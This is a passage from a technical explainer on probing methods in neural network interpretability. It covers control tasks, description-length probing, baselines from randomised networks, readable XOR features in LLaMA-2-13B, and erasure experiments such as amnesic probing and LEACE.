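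Li and colleagues drew the random tags after GPT-2 was trained, so its weights cannot contain them. An ordinary probe therefore has to identify the word from the network's state and memorise the tag itself, as Hewitt and Liang had said. The control score estimates how much a particular probe could memorise from particular states, which a researcher needs to know to interpret the probe's score on those states. Because the control score depends on the states as well as the probe, selectivity is safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers or networks.

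The reply is weaker for prompting, because GPT-2's own layers help look up the random tag. We therefore can't separate the network's contribution from the probe's.

### The argument for larger probes

Pimentel and colleagues argued that, in terms of information, there is no difference between a state that encodes a property and a probe that learns it, since a probe can learn the task only if the states contain what it needs. They also found the control tasks odd, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never varies. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although people also have to memorise much of their vocabulary.

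An alternative is to use *control functions*, which change the states but keep the labels the same. A control function might replace each BERT state with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. The gain is how much less uncertainty about the label remains with the original states than with the changed ones. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty is 3.61 bits before the probe sees anything, 0.39 bits given fixed word vectors and 0.23 bits given BERT's states, so the gain is 0.16 bits.

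Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting the probe's average loss into three terms:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the label T, and I(T; R) is the information the states R contain about T. The last term is the extra loss when the probe's predictions q differ from the true probabilities p. A low loss can come from informative states or from a probe that has learned the task well.

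Since the last term is never negative, even a perfect probe cannot beat the limit set by the states. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that a probe adds no information, but it can add computation, which matters for a claim about an intermediate result. A large probe that finds sin(10xₙ) at layer 0 correctly shows that the information is present there, but wrongly suggests that the network has already computed the sine.

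Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation between the two criteria ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. They regarded this as strong agreement because accuracy and loss, computed with the same control, correlated about as weakly. Choosing a probe by one criterion would still often give a different result from choosing by the other.

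The debate has since moved from the size of probes to their form. Two networks with identical outputs can have final hidden states that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift, so Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, require a family of probes to give the same set of readouts in either coordinate system. They prove that if such a family is also a linear space with finitely many adjustable coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, which is 1 for linear probes. On a task that required comparing two tokens, a simple degree-2 probe scored 17 to 20 points higher than a linear one on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

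A degree-2 probe can multiply two inputs, so it can compute XOR from copies of the two bits, and the input baseline must also use degree 2. In the sine task, a degree-2 probe still couldn't come close to computing the target from a copy of xₙ. For a normally distributed xₙ, a polynomial in xₙ would need a degree of about 100 to explain half of the variance of sin(10xₙ).

### Charging the probe for what it learns

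Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be large but count the cost. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ, the labels take

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits. Bob needs the probe too, so the *description length* also includes the cost of conveying it. If the states contain a simple pattern, a cheap probe is enough. If the labels are random, Alice has to pay for each word's label one way or another.

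Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly, with less precise weights costing less. The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, and both people train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

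K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, so a probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a finer version that updates the probe after every label.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers:

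| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kbit. At layer 0 the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, probably because a word's random tag never depends on context. Even so, the code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov trained the probe with the variational code, which removes unneeded units. The probe kept 33 and 49 units in its hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

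Description length is also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code. By this measure, layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2, contrary to what selectivity suggested.

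A short code still doesn't show that the network computed anything, since a target that is linear in the inputs has a short code at layer 0. As with R², it is more useful to compare the code length at a hidden state with the code length at the inputs. For the sines, a nonlinear probe would have to learn nine or ten waves from examples at layer 0 but only a straight line at layer 1, so the code should be much shorter at layer 1.

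### How many examples?

A probe can also score well by fitting noise. Take a linear regression with d neurons and N examples, and a target that has nothing to do with the neurons. After subtracting the mean, the target's values form a vector in a space of N − 1 dimensions. The regression keeps the part of this vector that lies in the d-dimensional subspace spanned by the neurons. The vector points in a random direction relative to that subspace, so the expected share of its squared length that falls inside is

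E[R²] = d/(N − 1)

or about d/N. With N − 1 or fewer neurons this is the average score for pure noise. With more, the fit is perfect and R² is 1, whatever the target. On new data, the same weights only add errors. For 128 normally distributed neurons and an unrelated target, the expected scores are approximately as follows:

| Examples | R² on the examples used for the fit | R² on new examples |
|---|---|---|
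| 256 | 0.50 | −1.02 |
| 1,280 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | −0.003 |

Wu and colleagues could therefore reuse their 50,000 sequences safely. A researcher with 1,000 examples and states of 4,096 numbers could fit any target perfectly and would learn nothing from the fit. Penalising large weights reduces this overfitting, but the researcher still needs a fresh test set to measure how much remains.

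The test set must also be large enough for the comparison. With 250 independent test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small pilot study to estimate how many more examples a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart.

### What must stay out of the test set

Holding out random hidden states is often not enough. States from the same text share most of their content, so a probe can predict the target for a test state from its similarity to a training state. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) collected an average of about 185 states from each worked answer by the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B. They assigned whole questions to five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on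 the other four. They also chose the penalty on large weights using only the training groups, because choosing it on the test group would leak information too.

Splitting the data by text does not stop a probe from memorising words, since the same word occurs in many texts. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word and put each word in only one part of the data. They considered control tasks unnecessary because a lookup table would be useless on new words.

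Splitting the data by word rules out memorising whole words, but related words such as "count" and "counts" can still fall on different sides of the split. A probe may also learn a rule that works on new words from spelling information already in their embeddings. The split shows that the probe generalises, but the input baseline is still needed to show that the network did some of the computation.

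### Controls for sequences and positions

Many researchers now shuffle labels instead of giving each word a fixed label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels and keeps the real test labels. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, shuffles labels separately within each part of the data to keep the label frequencies the same. Both controls can expose unbalanced labels or a faulty procedure, but they are poor measures of memorising. If each occurrence of a word gets an unrelated label, remembering the word doesn't help on the test set, so even a very large probe should score at chance.

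The same limit applies to comparisons of probe size. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes on the states of robot-control models to predict how much of a task remains, and compares probes of increasing width on real and shuffled labels. If width helps only with the real labels, the states contain information about progress that a linear probe misses. But the wider probe may still be computing the estimate from this information itself.

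Shuffling the labels has to preserve any pattern that a probe could exploit without reading the target. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained networks to track running quantities, such as how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. The count is always small at the first few positions, so a probe could beat chance just by estimating the position. Researchers can control for this by swapping whole lists of labels between sequences, which keeps the order within each list and the frequency of every label at every position. A probe that had learned only these frequencies would score as well on the swapped lists as on the real ones.

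Mehrafarin and Konstas had a similar problem with position. They copied hidden states from a model's worked answer into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the copy led to the right answer. States from early in the worked answer succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by estimating the position. They designed two controls:

| Labels | Average score, LLaMA 3.1 8B | Average score, Qwen 2.5 7B |
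|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random labels by position measure how well a probe can memorise positions, just as random tags measure how well it can memorise words. Shuffling labels within each position keeps that position's real success rate, so it measures how much that rate alone can explain. On average, neither control comes close to the real score. Results vary by task, and on one set of questions about causes, the probe for Qwen scored 0.524, slightly below its control with random labels.

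For an intermediate result of a calculation, the natural control is a random function of the inputs. Merin's test used four random functions of two digits as controls and found that selectivity for the sum was close to zero. High selectivity would not have settled whether the model computes the sum either, because a probe can recover the sum, but not most random functions of the digits, from a state that holds only their average. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, therefore requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that its author can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

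## Could the target be readable without having been learned?

A network may never have learned a target, even if the target has an input baseline of zero and the probe passes every control for memorising. A feedforward block with random weights is a nonlinear function of its input. Each unit responds to its own random mixture of the inputs, and some weighted sum of the responses may happen to follow the target, even when no weighted sum of the inputs can approximate it. Alain and Bengio found that random layers made the label easier to read in their untrained digit classifier.

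### What random layers make readable

Take a large set of on-off inputs, only a few of which are on at a time, and a layer of units that each compute r(w·x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero and the weights are standard normal. To read a AND b from this layer, sort the units into those whose weights for a and b have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If no other input is on, the average activations are:

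| Inputs on | Same signs | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Weights with the same sign reinforce each other when both inputs are on, and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The difference between the groups, divided by 0.47, is therefore a AND b. Since a and b are still in the hidden state, a probe can also compute a + b − 2·(a AND b), which is a XOR b. The random layer has made XOR readable even though its input baseline is zero when the two bits are fair and independent.

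*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide random layer almost certainly makes the ANDs of all pairs of inputs readable at once. For any one pair, the other inputs that are on add noise to each unit, but the noise averages out over many units. To keep the error below ε, the layer needs about 1/ε² units, up to logarithmic factors, provided the number of inputs that are on stays below a fixed limit.

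In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on this task, typically with 100 inputs, three on at a time, and 1,000 hidden units. An earlier account of the work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, compares them with networks whose first layer stayed random while only the linear readout was trained. The loss of the networks with a random first layer was worse by at most a constant factor. When ten or more inputs were on at a time, training sometimes left the first layer at its random starting values and adjusted only the readout, so a trained network can rely on features that came from its random initialization.

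The theorem covers only on-off inputs, so it does not apply to sin(10x), which completes about six waves between −2 and 2. In a weighted sum of units, each unit r(wx + b) adds one bend, at x = −b/w. A zigzag that bends at every peak and trough explains 96/π⁴, or about 99%, of a sine's variance, so twelve bends in the right places would be enough for this range.

In a random layer, the initial weights and biases determine where the bends fall. If every b is zero, they all fall at x = 0, and the curve has only two straight pieces however many units there are. A probe then does no better than one on x itself. If b and w come from the same normal distribution, about 70% of the bends fall between −2 and 2. For a block of 512 units, that is about 360 bends, or nearly 60 per wave, and a probe on the units could fit the sine closely. In a transformer, the position vector can supply the offsets even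 if the biases start at zero.

Probing the hidden state is harder because the 512 units reach it only through 128 fixed mixtures. Each mixture adds up hundreds of small bends, so it is close to a smooth curve. To recover a fast wave, the probe has to put large weights on nearly equal mixtures and subtract them. Those weights also magnify any unrelated variation, such as earlier inputs that attention has brought in.

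The sine in Wu and colleagues' experiment could therefore have been readable by accident, and they published no probe scores for untrained copies of their networks that would test this. Their myopic networks offer indirect evidence against it. Layer 2 of those networks could have learned to read any sines that happened to be available at earlier positions, yet the networks did barely better than they would have by ignoring the sum.

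### Testing against randomised networks

The direct way to check for accidental features is to fit the same probe to networks that have the same architecture but haven't learned anything. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. A researcher randomises the network B times, refits the probe each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

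If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. The added 1 counts the trained network itself. Including it guarantees that, for any B, when training makes no difference, p is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. A small B only limits how strong the evidence can be, because p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 for 100.

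Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks and with scores measured on held-out data.

The first was sentiment in film reviews. They averaged BERT's hidden states over each of 1,000 sentences and fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the review was positive. The probes scored far above chance at every layer, but none differed significantly from the random networks at the 5% level. At each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a test with more sentences might have found a difference there. The result still shows that a score clearly above 50% is not enough evidence that the network has learned something about sentiment, although such scores are usually read that way. Random networks can do well because their hidden states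 still carry information about which words a sentence contains.

The second task was to predict parts of speech from the states of single tokens, using 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers scored significantly above the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already readable from the token embeddings and remains readable after passing through random layers, so the comparison measures how much training adds.

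In the third, they averaged the states of Pythia-160m over the tokens of each place name and used a linear regression to predict the place's latitude and longitude. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 at the last layer after the random blocks. The trained blocks scored slightly higher than the random ones. By the final layers, this small gap in R² was about 25 times the standard deviation among the randomised networks, because those networks scored almost the same as each other. Most of the geographic information a probe could read was already in the embeddings.

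### Which networks to compare with

The third experiment would have asked a different question if the embeddings had been random too. Méloux and colleagues list several ways to randomise and ask researchers to report which one they used. Each keeps something fixed, and the test can only detect what it does not keep:

| Randomisation | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all weights | Architecture | Did training make the target more readable? |
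| Redraw the blocks, keep the embeddings | Learned word vectors | Did the trained blocks add anything to the word vectors? |
| Redraw one block | All other trained weights | Does readability depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffle the numbers within each weight matrix | The sizes of the trained weights | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their scale? |
| Use a partly trained copy | What the network had learned by then | Did the target become readable later in training? |
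| Rotate the hidden states at random | Everything a linear probe can read | Does a claim about single neurons depend on the choice of axes? |
| Shuffle the labels | The trained network | Could the probe have scored this well by chance? |

Redrawing and shuffling can give different answers. Many networks start training with all biases at zero, so a redrawn copy has zero biases again, while a shuffled copy keeps the trained biases in a different order. A target like sin(10x), which needs bends in many places, could therefore be readable from the shuffled copy but not from the redrawn one.

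Méloux and colleagues tested three targets, all of which can be predicted fairly well from the words alone. They suggest that a target with no linear relation to the tokens would be a useful contrast. An earlier experiment on a language model used such a target.

### XORs without an evident purpose

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute Rohin Shah's claim that language models often represent the XOR of two features even when there is no obvious reason to compute it. Marks took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated statements, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then ran LLaMA-2-13B, whose hidden states contain 5,120 numbers, on these statements and probed the state after layer 14 at the full stop.

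A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained the word "not", but not both (the XOR of the two). It is hard to see what use the model would have for this. The result also held when the names came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Every XOR that Marks tried was readable with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

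Marks then shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and repeated the experiment. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but for their XOR they did not beat the 75% that a linear classifier can reach from copies of the two features. This suggests that the architecture alone does not make the XOR readable. But Marks used only one shuffled network, and under Méloux and colleagues' formula a single randomised network can't give a p-value below 0.5. The gap between about 75% in the shuffled network and nearly 100% in the trained one is persuasive only if shuffled copies of a large model all behave similarly.

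The data split also caused some probes on the shuffled network to score well below 50%, which should not happen with a fair test set. In reply to commenters, Marks traced the low scores to randomly splitting a small, balanced dataset. Suppose five true and five false statements mention India. If all five true ones and three of the false ones land in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will get both wrong. The probes had 5,120 weights and only 2,400 training statements, so they could easily learn such patterns.

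The XOR labels have a stronger version of this problem. A statement and its negation have the same city and speaker but opposite XORs, so a probe that memorises cities in training tends to give wrong answers in testing. The flaw therefore can't explain the high scores on the real model. It may have lowered the scores on the shuffled network, which would exaggerate the difference between the two. Marks later ran a similar experiment with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check that the scores far below 50% came from the small dataset.

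### Why ordinary probes still work

Readable XORs seemed to Marks to conflict with a well-known fact, that probes often work on data somewhat different from their training data. Suppose that someone trains a probe for a on examples where b is always 0. In these examples, a and a XOR b are the same. If the state holds both equally strongly, the probe gives them equal weight. On new data where b is always 1, a XOR b equals 1 − a, so the probe's output is

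a + (1 − a) = 1

for every input, and it can no longer tell the two values of a apart. Yet a probe for whether a statement is true, trained only on Alice's statements, worked well on Bob's.

The conflict disappears if the model holds the XOR more weakly. If the XOR's direction has c times the strength of a's, a probe with the smallest possible weights will give it c times the weight, and the output when b is 1 becomes

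a + c²(1 − a)

This is 1 when a is 1, and c² when a is 0. The probe's threshold from training is (1 + c²)/2, which lies between these two values for any c below 1. Without noise, the probe therefore classifies every new example correctly, though by a smaller margin. Marks's plots support this explanation. "Not" and "Alice" varied along the first and third principal components of the states, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards.

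Newgas gives a related reason, based on the networks trained to compute ANDs. Their units fall into four classes, according to whether each of the two inputs has a positive or a negative weight. In a simplified version of the network, a readout for *a* needs total weights of at most 4 on any class, while a readout for the XOR needs up to 13.3. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they fit a probe, which favours the readout for *a* when both readouts fit the training data.

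### By-product or useful computation?

The experiment with shuffled weights suggests that the XORs become readable through training, but a network can acquire a readable quantity in training without being rewarded for computing it. Marks gave the most weight to an explanation of this kind. For example, it is useful for a model to represent "Michael" followed by "Jordan", which is an AND. Once a AND b is readable along with a and b, a XOR b is too. The combination "Alice and not" is unlikely to have a dedicated feature, but many useful features might each correlate slightly with it, and a probe could add them up. Marks still found near-perfect accuracy somewhat surprising, because it would take either a great many such features or a few very clean ones.

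One commenter proposed a simpler mechanism. Suppose that the model writes feature a along the direction v when b is absent, and along a slightly different direction v′ when b is present. This could happen because the same attention heads handle both features and have to divide their attention between them. The part of the state that carries a is then

a·v + ab·(v′ − v)

The product ab is a AND b, so a systematic difference between v and v′ is enough to make the XOR readable, although nothing in the model uses it.

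The rival view is that XORs are useful in general. Every Boolean function of a and b is a weighted sum of a, b, their XOR and a constant, so a model that computed XORs early would give its later layers access to all of these functions without another nonlinear step. Another commenter added that a transformer's early layers have little information about what later layers will use, so it may help to compute many combinations and discard most of them. If so, XORs should be rarer in models trained to be sparse, but nobody in the discussion had tested this. XORs with "not" also have a more specific use, because negation reverses the truth of a statement. A model might combine "not" with many other features by default, but that would not explain the XOR of "true" and "banana".

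A commenter who favoured the general-usefulness explanation also objected to the shuffled network as a test. Shuffling destroys general-purpose representations along with everything else, so probes should fail to find XORs there under either explanation. The commenter suggested looking at layers before the fourteenth instead, where XORs should be harder to read if the model builds them up gradually.

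No model can make all possible XORs linearly readable, whichever explanation is right. The XORs of different pairs of independent, fair bits are uncorrelated with each other and with the bits. When targets are uncorrelated, the R² values of linear probes on the same state can add up to at most the number of dimensions in that state. LLaMA-2-13B's state has 5,120 dimensions, so it can hold at most 100 such features together with all their pairwise XORs with an R² of 1 for every probe, since 100 features and 4,950 pairs make 5,050 targets. Including XORs of more than two features takes many more dimensions. One commenter proved that reading the XOR of every subset of n features without error takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, which limits LLaMA-2-13B to 24 features.

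### Attempts to replicate and explain the result

Others found XORs less readily than Marks did. One commenter probed a non-public model using 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes identified the speaker and the review's sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but did not exceed 75% on their XOR at any layer. Another commenter tested Pythia-70m, which is nearly 200 times smaller than LLaMA-2-13B, and found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. Both results are evidence against the idea that models represent the XOR of any two features they represent.

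In the same discussion, a commenter ran a toy experiment to test whether random layers alone could make XORs readable. The commenter passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random feedforward blocks, each of which added its output to its input. XORs of the inputs were not readable when the vector's entries were independent, but they became readable when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one. Language models do hold many features redundantly, though the commenter was unsure whether they do so enough to produce this effect.

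The theorem of Hänni and colleagues seems to imply the opposite, since under it random layers are sufficient without any copies. The difference is probably in the inputs. The theorem requires most inputs to be off, so that few of them disturb any given pair. In the toy experiment every entry is 1 or −1, so all of them add noise to every unit. Copying a shorter vector leaves fewer distinct features to interfere with one another.

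Hänni and colleagues offer their theorem as a possible explanation of Marks's XORs. If it were the whole explanation, the XORs should also have been readable in the shuffled LLaMA. They may not have been because too many features are active at once in real text, because the theorem describes much wider layers, or because the small dataset limited the probes' accuracy. Repeating the test with many shuffled copies and more data would help narrow down the reasons, but neither Hänni and colleagues nor Newgas did this.

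Newgas's explanation fits the shuffled network better. The networks trained to compute ANDs used nearly every unit for every pair because this averages out the noise. A probe can then read any other Boolean function of the pair, including XOR, from the same units. If a model needed ANDs within two unrelated groups of features, it might use one set of units for both groups, and a probe could then read XORs of features from different groups, even though the model never needed them. The evidence so far comes from toy networks, and *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* acknowledges that there is only indirect evidence for such circuits in real language models.

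## Does the network use what the probe reads?

Linear probes can read XORs from LLaMA-2-13B's hidden state, but the model may not use them. To find out, researchers have to change that state and see whether the output changes.

### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed early on that a probe can read information from a network that is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then probed the sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A second set had the same number of sentence pairs but mixed tenses.

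In one of the recurrent networks, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training (guessing gives 50%). Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so a linear probe might have scored lower.

Tense never varied in the first training set, so training gave that network no reason to discard it. In a second experiment, the irrelevant feature did vary. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. A probe still predicted whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller hidden states lowered the probe's accuracy but not the network's,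 which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it.

### Three ways to change a state

Suppose that a linear probe estimates the target as ẑ = w·h + b. To *remove* the probe's direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the state that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The probe now gives the same estimate, b, for every input. To *set* the target to a chosen value z*, the researcher moves the state along w until the estimate equals z*:

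h′ = h + ((z* − ẑ) / ‖w‖²) w

To *swap* the target, the researcher takes the state hₛ from a run on another input and copies over all of it, or only the part in some subspace. With P for the projection onto that subspace,

h′ = h + P(hₛ − h)

In each case the remaining layers then run as usual on the altered state.

Removing what the probe reads tests only whether the output gets worse, which almost any damage can cause. Setting or swapping it tests for a specific change that random damage is unlikely to produce. In the sine networks, changing the stored sine at position 20 from s to s* after layer 1 should change the output by s* − s at each of positions 21 to 30 where the switch is on, and nowhere else.

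Swapping a whole state changes everything it holds, so controls are needed to identify what caused an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applies such swaps to a language model that mentions candidate answers while it reasons. The swaps often changed which candidate the model mentioned next. When the new state came from another mention of the same candidate, the model kept that candidate 98.2% of the time, and a perturbation of the same size almost never had an effect, so the candidate's identity was responsible. The model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases with a swap, compared with 0.3% without one. This comparison was exploratory, but it shows how a candidate that is readable from the state can control the next mention and still not control the final answer.

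### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned removal into a systematic test:

1. Fit a linear classifier for a property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove every direction the classifier uses.
3. Fit a new classifier to what remains, and repeat until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the network predict words from the cleaned states.
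5. Compare its accuracy with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

The first three steps are called *iterative nullspace projection*. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT's final states, which contain 768 numbers each. The input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
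|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can easily read phrase boundaries from BERT, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions when the target word was visible. When the word was hidden, removing them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so BERT may use them slightly in that case. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

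The first row provides little evidence about grammatical roles, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions destroys nearly all the information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests and found that removing random dimensions did more damage than removing targeted ones in two of them. They then tried two gentler methods.

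*Mean projection* computes the average state for each label and removes the directions along which these averages differ. For K labels, it removes at most K − 1 directions. Once all labels have the same average state, no neuron covaries with any label, so by the formula R² = ρᵀC⁻¹ρ, a linear regression on the states has an R² of 0. *LEACE*, a related method, provably removes all linearly readable information about the label.

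| Property | Iterative projection (random) | Mean projection (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each removal. BERT depends on these properties, or on information that correlates with them, but far less than the first experiment suggested. Erasing grammatical roles lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in the first experiment.

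### What a new probe recovers

Many researchers remove only the one direction that their probe found. If the output barely changes, they conclude that the network doesn't need the target. Jiang tested whether removing that direction removes the target at all, using five kinds of small network, including transformers. The three tasks were to track the parity of a string of bits, the combined effect of a series of permutations, and the number of open brackets.

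After removing the direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered states. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's. The target also remained readable when Jiang removed every direction the original probe used, such as the ten a probe needs to distinguish eleven bracket counts.

Jiang explains the result with a state that holds two copies of a target, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, removing the direction it reads leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network fails if its later layers also read the first copy, but its output doesn't change if they read the second. The target is still in the state in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network could work without it.

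On the bracket task, removing one direction lowered a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the count. On the other two tasks, removing one direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. By contrast, iterative projection reduced it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of network type and task, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Jiang's appendix also lists losses of 19% and 32% from removing a single direction on the parity task, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9%.

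A negligible loss after removing one direction is therefore no evidence that the network doesn't use the target. A large loss is more informative than Jiang allows. Removing random directions with the same variance caused almost no loss, so the later layers must use something along the probe's direction. But what they use could be a correlate of the target, and the network might have used another copy of the same information instead if it had learned to.

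*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many task variables from networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Ablating these variables did about as much damage as random control ablations. However, the variables may have survived elsewhere in the state unless a new probe trained after the ablation fails to read them.

Jiang's finding is consistent with the proof that K − 1 directions are enough to erase K labels. Parity has two labels, so one direction is enough, but it need not be the probe's. In the two-copy example, the average states for the two values of y differ along (1, 1), and removing this direction leaves (0, 0). A probe's weights describe one good way to read the target, whereas erasing the target requires finding everywhere it is written. Jiang's iterative erasure needed 23 to 100 directions out of 128 for parity, while mean projection would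 need one and do far less incidental damage.

Erasure can also give a convincing negative result. In one network trained on parity, Jiang erased the target by removing 23 directions, after which a new probe was right only 51.4% of the time. The network's accuracy didn't fall, so it didn't need the target in linearly readable form at that layer, even though a probe could read it there before the erasure.

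The layer where a probe reads a target most accurately may also differ from the layer where removing the target affects the network most. In a 24-layer network trained on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate after the last layer, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

Later layers can restore information that a researcher has erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers may have drawn on nonlinear traces or correlated information that the erasure left behind.

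### Setting a variable to a new value

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tested whether they could control an intermediate variable. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, to continue sequences of pairs (x, y) where y = wx. The slope w varies between sequences and is never given as input. If the values of x are symmetric around zero, w is uncorrelated with every input, so a linear probe that recovers it shows that the network took a nonlinear step. But a network can also predict y without computing w, by multiplying an earlier y by the ratio of the new x to the earlier one.

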